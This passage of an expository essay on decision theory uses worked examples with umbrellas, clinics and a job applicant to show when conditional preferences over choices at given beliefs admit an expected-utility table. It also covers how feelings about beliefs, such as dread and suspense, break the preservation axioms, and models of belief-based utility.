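| a: nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b: umbrella | −0.2 | 0.8 | p − 0.2 |
| c: coat | −0.8 | 1.2 | 2p − 0.8 |
| d: waterproofs | −3.5 | 1.5 | 5p − 3.5 |

Each pair has one switching point, the value of p at which the walker is indifferent. Setting the expected utilities equal gives 0.2 for ab, 0.4 for ac, 0.6 for bc, 0.7 for ad, 0.825 for bd and 0.9 for cd. Her rankings are:

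| chance of rain | ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | a, b, c, d |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | b, a, c, d |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | b, c, a, d |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | c, b, a, d |
| 0.7 to 0.825 | c, b, d, a |
| 0.825 to 0.9 | c, d, b, a |
| above 0.9 | d, c, b, a |

If the switching point for coat and waterproofs moves from 0.9 to 0.95 and the other switching points stay the same, the only change is that the second-to-last ranking lasts until 0.95. Coat and waterproofs are next to each other in the ranking between 0.9 and 0.95, so reversing their order there affects no other comparison, and every ranking is still transitive. Each pair still switches once, with a single point of indifference, so it still satisfies the axioms for a pair.

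Yet no table fits. To see why, suppose one did. We can subtract the entries for a from every row, which leaves all the rankings unchanged and makes the utility of a zero. The switching points with a then require the other expected utilities to be

β(p − 0.2), γ(p − 0.4) and δ(p − 0.7)

for b, c and d, where β, γ and δ are positive. Since b and c tie at 0.6, 0.4β = 0.2γ, so γ = 2β. Since b and d tie at 0.825, 0.625β = 0.125δ, so δ = 5β. The coat and the waterproofs therefore tie where 2(p − 0.4) = 5(p − 0.7), which is at p = 0.9. Five of the switching points determine the sixth.

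The problem with this walker's preferences appears when we compare how strongly she prefers one thing to another across several pairs. It is hard to see by looking at one belief at a time, and none of her rankings contains a cycle. Whether someone could still exploit her is a separate question.

### The diversity axiom

Gilboa and Schmeidler solve this with the diversity axiom, which requires every strict ordering of up to four choices to occur at some belief. If a conditional preference relation satisfies diversity and the axioms for a pair, it has an expected-utility representation. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the resulting utilities "almost-unique". They can be changed only by rescaling the whole table or shifting all the entries for one state, as with the first umbrella table.

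Diversity makes the indifference sets cross. With three choices, b ranks below a and above c at some belief, and above both at another. Between these beliefs is one at which a and b tie while b is still above c. Similarly, there is a belief at which a and b tie while b is below c. On the line joining these two tie beliefs, a and b tie throughout, by preservation of indifference, and the preference between b and c reverses. By continuity, all three choices tie somewhere on the line. Small changes in the belief don't alter strict preferences, so we can choose starting beliefs that give every state positive probability. Transitivity then ensures that the utility difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c equals the difference between a and c.

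Four choices contain four triples, and each triple might still require different factors, as in the example with the waterproofs. If two triples disagreed, the differences d(a, b), d(b, c) and d(b, d) would have to satisfy some linear equation of the form

x d(a, b) + y d(b, c) + z d(b, d) = 0

at every belief, with x, y and z not all zero. But diversity supplies a belief for every way of placing a, c and d above or below b. At one of these beliefs every nonzero term on the left is positive, so the equation fails. The triples have to agree.

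However, diversity rules out many ordinary agents who do have a table. The umbrella in the earlier example is a compromise between nothing and the coat, and the walker never ranks it last, even if we correct her preferences so that a table fits. Two of the six orderings therefore never occur. Similarly, suppose someone who values every pound equally is deciding whether to stake nothing, £10 or £20 on a horse at fixed odds. She wants to stake as much as possible if the bet is good and nothing if it is bad, so the £10 stake is never strictly best or strictly worst.

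Diversity is impossible when there are too few states for the number of choices. With two states, four choices have at most six switching points and so at most seven of the 24 strict rankings that diversity requires. The table with the waterproofs therefore violates diversity before we change anything. Three choices with two states can have at most four of their six rankings. With three states, four choices can have at most 18 of their 24.

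None of these agents is behaving oddly, and as Perea points out, diversity can fail even when no choice is weakly dominated.

### Linear preference intensity

Perea replaces diversity with two axioms, three-choice and four-choice linear preference intensity. The earlier axioms already make preference intensity vary linearly with the belief for a single pair of choices, but when there are more choices, the intensities for different pairs must also be comparable.

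Switching points let us state this requirement exactly. Take a straight line of beliefs, let t measure the position along it, and write t(ab) for the position at which a and b tie. Each difference changes at a constant rate along the line. At t(ac), d(a, b) and d(b, c) have to cancel out, so

(rate of d(a, b)) / (rate of d(b, c)) = [t(bc) − t(ac)] / [t(ac) − t(ab)].

The right-hand side contains only points of indifference, so the agent's preferences reveal how fast one intensity changes compared with another. (If a pair has no tie on the part of the line inside the simplex, but does reverse elsewhere, we can extend its difference at the same constant rate until it reaches zero.) Wherever the points involved are distinct, linear intensity requires the following:

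- For three choices, the ratio is the same on any two parallel lines of beliefs.
- For four choices, the ratios from different triples on the same line agree, so that

[t(bc) − t(ac)] / [t(ac) − t(ab)] × [t(cd) − t(bd)] / [t(cd) − t(bc)] = [t(bd) − t(ad)] / [t(ad) − t(ab)].

The first condition involves parallel lines because a linear function changes at the same rate along all of them. In the second condition, the left side multiplies a comparison of ab with bc by a comparison of bc with bd. The product should equal the direct comparison of ab with bd on the right.

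The walker with three states fails the first condition. When snow is ruled out, her switching points are 20, 40 and 60 per cent rain, and the ratio is (60 − 40)/(40 − 20) = 1. On the parallel line where the chance of snow stays at 10 per cent and only rain and dry weather vary, she is indifferent between umbrella and nothing at a zero chance of rain, between coat and nothing at 30 per cent, and between coat and umbrella at 48 per cent. The ratio there is (48 − 30)/(30 − 0) = 0.6. Had her switching point for coat and nothing been 24 per cent, as the table with k = 1 implies, the ratio would have stayed at 1.

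With only two states there is just one line, so the first condition has nothing to compare and the second does all the work. For the original switching points, the left-hand side is

(0.2/0.2) × (0.075/0.3) = 0.25,

and the right-hand side is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. If the coat and the waterproofs tie at 0.95, the second factor becomes 0.125/0.35, or about 0.36, while the right-hand side is still 0.25. Put another way, her choices among nothing, umbrella and waterproofs imply that her preference between umbrella and waterproofs changes four times as fast as her preference between nothing and umbrella. If we work it out through the coat instead, we get 2.8 times.

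Five or more choices require no further condition. Suppose the switching points are distinct. We fix the unit for a and b, then use the triple a, b, x to find the unit for each further choice x. For any two further choices x and y, the four-choice condition for a, b, x and y ensures that the preference between x and y agrees with their assigned utilities. One utility table therefore covers every pair of choices.

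Perea proves that if no choice is weakly dominated, his axioms hold exactly when an expected-utility representation exists. This is a stronger kind of result than one that relies on diversity, because it covers every agent with a table except those with weakly dominated choices.

### Weakly dominated choices

If one choice weakly dominates another, the preference between them never reverses, and there may be no point of indifference. Conditions on switching points then place no constraint on that preference.

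Suppose the walker prefers the coat to the waterproofs at every belief, even when she is certain of rain, and her other five switching points are as before. Her rankings are still transitive, since her ranking stays c, d, b, a from 0.825 to 1. Her preference between the coat and the waterproofs trivially satisfies the axioms for a pair. But the other five switching points imply that the waterproofs are better above 0.9, so no table fits. The four-choice condition doesn't rule this out, because it uses the value of t(cd), which doesn't exist here. We would have to require directly that the differences for the other pairs add up to a difference with the right sign.

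When one choice dominates another, we cannot learn the size of the gap in utility from her preferences between those two alone, as with the umbrella that doubled as a walking stick. But we can sometimes learn it from her preferences involving other choices. Suppose a second umbrella is the same as the first but heavier, so that its utility is lower by 0.1 whatever the weather. Suppose also that she can choose nothing, and that she ranks nothing equal to the heavier umbrella at a 30 per cent chance of rain. The heavier umbrella's expected utility must then be η(p − 0.3) for some positive η. The lighter umbrella's is p − 0.2, which has to be higher at every belief, so η must lie between 2/3 and 8/7. If the coat, with expected utility 2p − 0.8, is also available again and ties with the heavier umbrella at 50 per cent, then 0.2η = 0.2, so η is 1 and the gap is exactly 0.1.

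When no choice is weakly dominated, the differences are normally unique up to a single positive factor shared by all pairs, so Perea can add preference intensities from different pairs. The bettor at fixed odds is an exception because her preference switches at the same belief for all three pairs. We therefore cannot tell from her preferences whether the second £10 matters as much to her as the first.

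### Utilities for cells and utilities for consequences

In the slammed-door example, two cells with the same visible result could have different utilities. Game theorists usually assign one utility to each possible end of the game, so any two cells with the same consequence must have the same utility.

One might expect this to follow if the player cares only about consequences. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea shows that it need not. His example is a game in which a player has three strategies and her two opponents have four combinations of strategies between them, which are the states. The table gives the consequence in each cell, labelled z₁ to z₈, with its utility in brackets:

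| | state 1 | state 2 | state 3 | state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first strategy | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| second strategy | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
| third strategy | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

In state 1 the player prefers z₇ to z₁, and in state 3 she prefers z₁ to z₈. So she seems to prefer z₇ to z₈. But in state 2 she is indifferent between z₇ and z₂, and in state 4 between z₂ and z₈, which suggests that z₇ and z₈ are equally good. No assignment of utilities to consequences can satisfy all four comparisons.

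Even so, her ranking of any two strategies depends only on the probabilities they give to consequences. In this game, the probabilities for two different strategies determine her whole belief, so she never has to treat two different beliefs alike. For each pair of strategies, some utility function on consequences represents her preference. No single function represents her preferences over all three pairs, for much the same reason as before. Such a function would require intensities to add up across pairs, here from one consequence to another, and hers do not.

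Perea also gives three conditions, any of which removes the problem if the player has an expected-utility representation and no weakly dominated strategies: she has only two strategies, every player observes all past moves, or there are only two players and neither forgets what they did or knew.

### Why it matters that the belief is given

Allowing utilities to depend on the state usually makes it impossible to find out what someone believes. An observer who sees only which bets a person accepts learns about the product of probability and utility in each state, and many combinations give the same product. Tsakas, in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets this out with a formula. Suppose a belief μ and utilities uₛ represent someone's choices among bets. Take any other belief μ̃ that gives every state positive probability, and replace the utilities with

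ũₛ = (μ(s) / μ̃(s)) uₛ.

Each probability-weighted utility is the same as before, so μ̃ and ũ represent exactly the same choices.

In an earlier version of *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) gives the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. She values extra money more if he recovers. Tsakas supposes that she is indifferent about buying insurance with a premium of $10,000 and a payout of $100,000, which would leave her $10,000 poorer if her husband recovers and $90,000 richer if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think that he has a 90 per cent chance of recovering. If a dollar is worth six times as much to her when he recovers, she must think that his chance is only 60 per cent.

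Savage chose the representation in which utility does not depend on the state. He admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but was willing to accept it until someone found something better. Such a representation does not always exist. Tsakas points out that the woman might be risk-seeking about money if her husband is healthy and risk-neutral if he is not, and no single utility function for money could then represent her preferences in both states.

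For a conditional preference relation, the belief is given and only the utilities are unknown. We would ask the woman what probability of recovery would make her indifferent about the insurance. If she says 90 per cent, a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. If she says 60 per cent, it is worth six times as much to her when he recovers. Gilboa and Schmeidler can therefore let utilities depend on the state and still identify them almost uniquely. But we could not tell from her answers how much she wants her husband to recover, just as we could not tell how much the first walker dislikes snow.

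Several earlier theories also used preferences under stipulated probabilities, but Tsakas considers such hypothetical choices cumbersome to collect. His method uses only ordinary bets and a second uncertainty, called a proxy. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an equal chance of receiving the drug or a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he received. Her choices between bets on the drug and bets on the placebo, all of which count only if he recovers, therefore reveal her probability that he had the drug, given recovery. Similar bets reveal her probability that he had the drug, given that he stays paralysed.

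If these probabilities are 60 and 20 per cent, she must put her husband's overall chance of recovery at 75 per cent, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 gives the known 50 per cent chance of the drug. His chance of recovery on the placebo is then 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. This is what she would have believed without the trial, so we can infer that she was indifferent about the insurance because she values money six times as much if he recovers than if he does not.

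## When caring about beliefs breaks the axioms

The anxious walker dreads rain even on days when it stays dry. Whether a table of fixed utilities can represent her preferences depends on how her dread changes with her belief about rain and how it differs between choices.

Write the value of choice c at belief p as

V(c, p) = Σₛ p(s) u(c, s) + g(c, p).

The sum is ordinary expected utility. The *belief term* g(c, p) is what the agent gains or loses by holding the belief p when she has chosen c, apart from the outcome. *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences* (Dillenberger and Raymond, 2019) splits value similarly. In that paper, the agent receives news before she learns the outcome. Her total value is the expected utility of the outcome plus the expected utility of her beliefs, counted first when the news arrives and again when the outcome does.

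Without restrictions on g, the formula can represent every conditional preference relation over finitely many choices, so it rules nothing out. At each belief, we can give the worst choice a value of 1, the next worst a value of 2 and so on, then set g equal to the difference between each choice's value and its expected utility.

For two choices a and b, the total difference in value is

D(p) = d(p) + g(a, p) − g(b, p),

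where d(p) is the difference in expected utility. The agent prefers a where D(p) is positive and b where it is negative. A table represents her preferences exactly when some linear function L(p) = Σₛ p(s) l(s) is positive, negative and zero at the same beliefs as D, because the numbers l(s) can then serve as the utility differences. By the theorem for pairs, this is also exactly when her preferences satisfy continuity and both preservation axioms. L does not have to equal d, and only the sign of D matters.

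### Feelings that leave no trace

If the belief term is the same for every choice, it cancels out. For example, if a patient would worry about a diagnosis just as much whichever clinic she chose, the worry doesn't affect her choice.

Choices also cannot reveal a belief term that is linear in p. Suppose an agent who has chosen c gets enjoyment h·p(s) from hoping for state s. Adding this to the expected utility of c gives the same total as adding h to u(c, s). Dread works the same way with a negative h. In the first umbrella table, leaving the umbrella at home had utilities of 5 for dry, 0 for rain and 3 for snow. If the walker without an umbrella also suffers dread equal to twice the probability of rain, we can replace the 0 with −2. At the forecast of 50 per cent dry, 30 per cent rain and 20 per cent snow, the value of leaving it falls from 3.1 to 2.5, so she now takes the umbrella, which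 is worth 2.8. The new table predicts her choices correctly, even though it assigns all of the dread to rainy days and she suffers just as much of it on dry ones.

Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, gives an example of a belief-dependent taste that turns out to be linear. A donor with 10 units of money chooses how much of it, x, to give away, and only an uncertain fraction e of the gift will arrive. She enjoys expecting her gift to do good, so her value is

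log(10 − x) + x · (expected value of e).

For each gift, the formula is linear in the donor's belief about e, so a table with log(10 − x) + ex in each cell gives exactly the same rankings. A donor who enjoys her own expectation therefore gives the same amount as one who cares only about what arrives. Both give 8 if they expect half of the gift to arrive, and 6 if they expect a quarter. Salonia nevertheless presents this case as a departure from expected utility, because what the donor learns about e changes her taste for giving.

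The belief can also rescale every difference by a positive factor. For example, a patient may care less about everything as bad news becomes more likely, so that D(p) = k(p)L(p), with k(p) falling from 1 to one half. Her preferences weaken but never reverse. For a pair of choices, every case that leaves no trace has this form, with k equal to 1 in the cases above, because if D and L always have the same sign, D/L is positive wherever they are not zero. With three or more choices, a table still exists if the same factor applies to every pair, but if the factors differ, the tables for the pairs may not combine into one.

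Caring about other people's beliefs need not break the axioms either. In *Common Belief in Rationality in Psychological Games*, Perea (2025) studies games in which preferences can depend directly on higher-order beliefs (beliefs about what others believe). Suppose a player feels guilty when she disappoints someone who expected a lot from her. The other person's expectation is a fact about the world that the player does not control. If the states include it, the guilt can go into the table like any other consequence.

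### The two clinics

Now consider a patient who is unsure whether she carries a gene variant, and let p be the probability she gives to carrying it. She can go to a discreet clinic, a, or an ordinary clinic, b, for the same care. The discreet clinic is more expensive, which makes it worse by 0.5 whether or not she carries the variant. At the ordinary clinic, posters and questionnaires keep reminding her of what she doesn't know. The reminders cost her 4p(1 − p), which is zero if she is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half. The discreet clinic's total advantage is therefore

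D(p) = 4p(1 − p) − 0.5.

| probability of carrying the variant | advantage of the discreet clinic | preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | ordinary |
| 0.1 | −0.14 | ordinary |
| 0.146 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | discreet |
| 0.854 | 0 | indifferent |
| 0.9 | −0.14 | ordinary |
| 1 | −0.5 | ordinary |

She strictly prefers the ordinary clinic at p = 0 and at p = 1, so preservation of strict preference requires her to prefer it everywhere in between, but at p = 0.5 she prefers the discreet one. That preference also violates preservation of indifference, which requires her to be indifferent at 0.5 because she is indifferent at about 0.146 and 0.854. Continuity holds because D changes gradually and must pass through zero before her preference can reverse.

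Suppose one doctor tells the patient that she carries the variant and another tells her that she doesn't. If she knew which doctor to trust, she would choose the ordinary clinic either way. While she is unsure, she chooses the discreet one. The earlier argument about two conflicting forecasts fails here because being unsure is bad for her in itself, but only at the ordinary clinic.

Unease of the same shape can also stay hidden. If the reminders cost her at most 0.4 instead of 1, she would choose the ordinary clinic at every belief, and a table would fit. Or suppose the discreet clinic also specialises in carriers, so that it is better by 1 if she carries the variant and worse by 1 if she doesn't. Without reminders she would switch at p = 0.5. If the reminders cost her 2p(1 − p), the total difference is

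2p − 1 + 2p(1 − p) = 2(1.707 − p)(p − 0.293).

The factor 1.707 − p is always positive, so she switches once, at 0.293. With two states, the axioms require only a single switching point. An observer would conclude that the discreet clinic matters about 2.4 times as much to her if she is a carrier as if she is not, and her choices between these two clinics would not reveal the mistake.

With a third state, the unease shows up in her preferences. Suppose there are two variants, one mild and one severe, and the discreet clinic is better by 1 if she carries either. Suppose also that the reminders reduce her utility by 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals 2p(1 − p) when only two states are possible, so she is indifferent at 29.3 per cent mild with no chance of severe, and at 29.3 per cent severe with no chance of mild. Halfway between these beliefs, each variant has a probability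 of about 14.6 per cent. Without the reminders, the discreet clinic's expected utility would be lower by 0.414, but the reminders reduce her utility at the other clinic by 0.457, so she strictly prefers the discreet clinic. The points of indifference lie on an arc of a circle instead of a straight line. With three states, this kind of unease violates preservation of indifference however small it is, as long as her preference reverses somewhere.

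Extra choices can also reveal a belief term, though sometimes the violation of the axioms is very small. Consider the earlier table with nothing, an umbrella, a coat and waterproofs, and only two states, dry and rain. Suppose the walker enjoys the suspense when she is fully dressed for rain, which adds 0.4p(1 − p) to the value of the waterproofs. Each pair of choices still has one switching point, so each pair satisfies the axioms for two choices. But given the other five switching points, Perea's four-choice condition requires the coat and waterproofs to tie at an 88.4 per cent chance of rain. They tie at 88.7 per cent, a difference too small for any real walker to report.

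### Which motives threaten which axioms

If we can write a feeling as a belief term, preferences that include it are still complete and transitive, because each choice has a single value at each belief, and ranking choices by a number cannot leave gaps or produce cycles. The preferences are also continuous if the feeling changes gradually with the belief. The preservation axioms are more likely to fail.

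| motive | how it depends on the belief | axioms at risk |
|---|---|---|
| hope or dread in proportion to probability | linear | none |
| hope or dread that grows unevenly | curved | both preservation axioms |
| suspense | highest when the agent is most unsure | both preservation axioms |
| hope while any chance remains | jumps when the probability leaves zero | continuity |
| relief only at certainty | jumps when doubt disappears | continuity, preservation of strict preference |
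| failure to notice small changes | small differences have no effect | preservation of strict preference, transitivity |

Dread probably often grows unevenly as the risk rises. Going from no chance of a disease to a 5 per cent chance may well feel worse than going from 45 to 50 per cent. But as the specialist clinic example showed, a curved term causes a violation only if it bends the line of indifference or adds a second switching point.

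Suspense can be pleasant or unpleasant, and expected disappointment can depend on probability in the same way that suspense does. Suppose a patient hopes for good news, which she thinks has probability p, and is disappointed in proportion to p if it doesn't come. She expects to be disappointed with probability 1 − p, so her expected disappointment is proportional to p(1 − p). An observer who sees only her choices between clinics could not tell this disappointment from suspense. Dillenberger and Raymond distinguish utility from the level of a belief, as in looking forward to a holiday, from utility from a change in belief, as in this kind of disappointment.

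Hope can break continuity when its size doesn't depend on the odds. Suppose an experimental treatment is worse than the standard one by 0.5 in cost and discomfort, but gives the patient hope worth 1 as long as it has any chance of working. She prefers the standard treatment when that chance is zero and the experimental one whenever it is above zero, so she is never indifferent between them. Both preservation axioms still hold.

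Relief that comes only with certainty usually does more damage to the axioms. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2014) attributes many violations of the independence axiom to people's attraction to options without risk. Allais's example shows how this affects the axioms for a pair. Let the utilities of nothing, one million and five million be 0, 1 and 1.5, and add 0.5 to the value of the safe option whenever it guarantees a million. If the 89 per cent is on white, the safe option is better by 0.01 − 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.46. If it is on grey, the million is no longer guaranteed, and the risky option is better by 0.04.

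Suppose the ball is certainly black or red, with red ten times as likely. The safe option guarantees a million and is better by about 0.14. If grey has any chance, however small, the bonus disappears and the risky option is better. Her preference flips without passing through indifference, which violates continuity. It also violates preservation of strict preference. She is indifferent when certain of grey and strictly prefers the safe option when certain of black or red, so the axiom requires her to prefer the safe option at every belief strictly between the two.

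An agent who fails to notice small changes is a different case, because she doesn't value any belief for its own sake. If she treats two clinics as equally good whenever the difference between them is small, she is indifferent over a band of beliefs, like the walker whose band runs from 20 to 30 per cent. With three clinics she can also violate transitivity. Suppose a is better than b by 0.3, b is better than c by 0.3, and she notices only differences above 0.5. She is then indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but prefers a to c. If she instead overlooks small changes in the probability, she may violate continuity. For example, if she rounds every probability to the nearest 10 per cent and should switch choices at 25 per cent, she switches without ever being indifferent.

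Indecision and regret, which a belief term cannot capture, can break the remaining axioms. A patient who can't decide how much quality of care to give up for peace of mind may be unable to rank clinics at some beliefs, which violates completeness. If her feelings about one clinic depend on which other clinic she turned down, as with regret, then no clinic has a single value at a given belief, and her preferences may form a cycle, which would violate transitivity.

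### A practical cause of the same pattern

Uncertainty also makes it harder to plan. In the LessWrong forum post *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, the user kilobug compares two gambles. One gives an equal chance of a trip to Ecuador or a laptop, and the other an equal chance of a trip to Ecuador or a trip to Iceland. Kilobug prefers the laptop to Iceland, so independence requires choosing the first gamble. But the second gamble guarantees a trip, so someone who chooses it can book time off work, buy a backpack and apply for a passport before knowing the destination. Kilobug concludes that uncertainty lowers a gamble's value by an amount that is not linear in the probabilities.

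An agent who doesn't care about her beliefs can show the same pattern of preferences between the two clinics because she has to plan ahead. Suppose the ordinary clinic requires the patient to book either a follow-up treatment or a holiday before she gets her result. The right booking is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. She books whichever is more likely to be right, so the clinic's value is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The discreet clinic lets her book afterwards for a fee, which makes it worth 0.75 whatever the result. She prefers the ordinary clinic when p is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and the discreet one in between.

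The violation disappears if we count "ordinary clinic with treatment booked" and "ordinary clinic with holiday booked" as separate choices. Each then has fixed utilities in the two states, so all three choices fit into one table. A reply to kilobug's post proposes the same remedy, listing each of the three gifts twice, with and without preparation. This doesn't remove the violation for the patient who dislikes the reminders, because she has no booking or other hidden decision to list separately. So before we attribute a violation to feelings about beliefs, we have to check that the choices include everything the agent could do to prepare.

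### Evidence from people who avoid information

Avoiding information, for example by refusing a free medical test, is a separate matter from violating the axioms. Someone deciding whether to take the test compares staying unsure with a gamble over the beliefs she might hold afterwards, but a conditional preference relation never compares one belief with another. Refusing the test looks like a clear example of caring about beliefs for their own sake because, as Salonia notes, more information is always desirable under expected utility.

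For example, suppose a patient's dread equals the square of the probability that she carries the variant, whichever clinic she goes to. At 50 per cent, her dread is 0.25. A test would change it to either 1 or 0, which is 0.5 on average, so she refuses the test if it has no other use. But the dread cancels out when she compares the clinics, so it cannot make her violate any axiom.

Conversely, a patient can violate both preservation axioms but never refuse a free test. Suppose the ordinary clinic is worth 4p² − 10p and the discreet one −6p − 0.5. The difference is still 4p(1 − p) − 0.5, so she violates both axioms. At 50 per cent, the discreet clinic is her better option, worth −3.5. If she first took a test and then picked the better clinic, she would get −6 or 0, which is −3 on average, so she takes the test.

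The genetic test for Huntington's disease is the best-known example of a test people avoid. Huntington's is a fatal inherited brain disorder, and someone with an affected parent usually has a 50 per cent chance of having inherited it. The test can detect it years before symptoms appear. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, 2013) used data from a study that followed about 1,000 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined. Over roughly ten years, fewer than one in ten took it, although it cost them little. The figure is low partly because people who were eager to know would often have taken the test already, and so were not in the study. Even so, it suggests that many people would rather stay unsure.

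The untested people were also too optimistic about their health, and made decisions such as when to retire as if they did not have the disease. This makes the axioms harder to test, because the framework takes the belief as given. If someone with a 50 per cent risk has persuaded herself that it is only 20 per cent, a researcher who assumes she believes it is 50 per cent could find a violation where there is none. In Salonia's model, the agent expects to distort her beliefs towards what she would like to be true, and Salonia shows how a rich enough set of choices could reveal both her tastes and the distortion.

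In *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, Rebecca Thornton (2008) randomly assigned cash incentives to people in rural Malawi for collecting their HIV test results. Without an incentive, 34 per cent collected them, and even the smallest incentive doubled that share. Such a small payment would probably not have persuaded so many people if most of those who stayed away had dreaded the result. The effort of the trip may have mattered more. Staying away from a results centre is therefore weak evidence that a person's utility includes a belief term, and it doesn't show what shape that term has.

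*Neurobiological Substrates of Dread* (Gregory Berns and colleagues, 2006) provides more direct evidence of anticipatory feelings. The researchers scanned the brains of 32 volunteers who were waiting for electric shocks, and let them choose between shocks of different strengths and delays. Some chose a stronger shock sooner over a weaker one later, so waiting must have been unpleasant in itself. But the volunteers knew that a shock was coming. The experiment varied how long they dreaded it, whereas the preservation axioms concern changes in its probability.

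For a direct test, a researcher could offer the same people the same two options at several probabilities, with their plans held fixed. In the clinic example, each person would choose between the two clinics at a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of carrying the variant. Anyone who strictly prefers the ordinary clinic at 10 and 90 per cent but the discreet one at 50 violates preservation of strict preference, even if she would never refuse a test for the variant.

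## Treating beliefs as part of the outcome

The usual way to repair these violations is to include the agent's beliefs in the outcome. A dry walk after three hours of dread is worse than a dry walk without it, so the two can be treated as different outcomes. If the outcome is "dry walk, having thought rain likely", it can have a fixed utility, and the agent can again maximise expected utility.

### How a curve becomes a straight line

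Write (x, p) for the result x together with the belief p that the agent held beforehand. If x(c, s) is the result of choice c in state s, the expected utility of c at p is

Σₛ p(s) U(x(c, s), p),

where U assigns a utility to each pair. The earlier formula, which added a belief term to ordinary expected utility, has this form as long as the result records which choice the agent made.

Suppose a woman has applied for a job abroad and will get the decision in a month. Getting the job is worth 2 to her, and not getting it is worth 0. While she waits, she enjoys imagining her new life, which is worth p² if she believes her chance of getting the job is p. She now believes it is 50 per cent. A friend at the company could tell her today whether her chance is really 80 or 20 per cent, and she thinks these equally likely.

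| pair | utility | probability without the hint | probability with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, 80% | 2.64 | 0 | 0.4 |
| no job, 80% | 0.64 | 0 | 0.1 |
| job, 50% | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| no job, 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| job, 20% | 2.04 | 0 | 0.1 |
| no job, 20% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 |

The expected utility is 1.25 without the hint and 1.34 with it. Her overall chance of getting the job is 50 per cent in both cases, so the two cases must have equal value under a theory based only on results.

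Her value at belief p is 2p + p², and the value of the hint is the average of her values at 80 per cent (2.24) and at 20 per cent (0.44). The formula is linear in the probabilities of the pairs, even though it isn't linear in p.

This is why the preservation axioms can fail while independence holds. Getting the hint is a mixture of the 80 per cent and 20 per cent lotteries. Staying at 50 per cent is a different lottery that shares no prize with either of them, so independence doesn't restrict how good it is. The patient who wanted the discreet clinic only when she was unsure also satisfies every axiom once her outcomes include her beliefs.

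Applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to outcome-belief pairs requires the agent to rank every lottery over them, including some that she could never face if her beliefs were accurate. One such lottery gives the applicant "no job, 100%" for certain, so she is sure to be refused after a month of being sure she would succeed. The wet stroll on a dry day posed the same problem for Savage's agent. Economists who study these preferences therefore usually have the agent rank only two-stage lotteries, in which some news arrives first and the result follows later.

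### When uncertainty resolves

In the best-known theory of this kind, from Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, the agent may care when she finds out. Let P(pᵢ) be the probability that the first-stage news leaves her with belief pᵢ about the result. If the only payoff comes at the end, her value is

V(P) = Σᵢ P(pᵢ) f(Σₓ pᵢ(x) u(x)),

where f is an increasing function. The inner sum is ordinary expected utility after the news, and f converts it into value before the news. With payoffs at several dates, the calculation repeats this step backwards from the last date.

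The applicant fits this formula, with u equal to 2 for the job and 0 otherwise, and f(v) = v + v²/4. If she could learn the decision today, her value would be half of f(2), or 1.5, which is more than she gets from the hint. An agent whose f curves upwards prefers to know early, and one whose f curves downwards prefers to know late. If f is a straight line, timing makes no difference and the formula reduces to expected utility. In all other cases, as Kreps and Porteus point out, no single cardinal utility function on payoffs represents the agent's choices.

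The theory assumes independence at each date separately, and that the agent's plans for later agree with what she will want later. It drops only Reduction, so two lotteries with the same overall probabilities need not be equally good. Because f is increasing, an applicant who wants the job must always prefer a higher chance of getting it. The theory therefore rules out some familiar feelings, such as a dislike of suspense so strong that she would rather have no chance than a 30 per cent chance.

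### Levels of belief and changes in belief

Dillenberger and Raymond allow for her, and for people who react to changes in their beliefs. Let π be the overall probabilities of the results before any news. The value of a two-stage lottery is

V(P) = Σₓ π(x) u(x) + Σᵢ P(pᵢ) ν₁(π, pᵢ) + Σᵢ P(pᵢ) Σₓ pᵢ(x) ν₂(pᵢ, x).

This is the split described earlier, where ν₁ is the effect of moving from π to pᵢ and ν₂ is the effect of moving from pᵢ to certainty.

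For example, suppose another applicant with a 50 per cent chance enjoys each rise in her chances and minds each fall twice as much. News that takes her to 75 or 25 per cent lowers her utility by 0.125 on average, since half the time she gains 0.25 and half the time she loses 0.5. The final decision then lowers it by another 0.1875 on average, for a total loss of 0.3125. The total loss is only 0.25 if she gets no news before the decision, or if she learns the decision at once, so she prefers to get all her news in one go and doesn't mind when. Dillenberger and Raymond prove that people who care only about the level of their beliefs can never strictly prefer to get all their news at once. A preference for early news is less informative, because every version of their theory allows it.

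They characterise each version by how much of the independence axiom it keeps. The lotteries in the table are two-stage, and the agent compares two of them before and after each is mixed with the same third lottery.

| what matters | belief terms | when independence holds |
|---|---|---|
| changes in belief | ν₁(π, pᵢ), ν₂(pᵢ, x) | all three lotteries have the same overall probabilities |
| level at the start of each period | ν₁(π), ν₂(pᵢ) | the two compared lotteries have the same overall probabilities |
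| level at the end of each period | ν₁(pᵢ), ν₂(x) | always |

All three versions also need completeness, transitivity and continuity. The first two need one more axiom, which puts lotteries with different overall probabilities on a common scale. Suppose P and Q share one set of overall probabilities, and R and S share another. If P is at least as good as R, and Q at least as good as S, then any mixture of P and Q must be at least as good as the same mixture of R and S.

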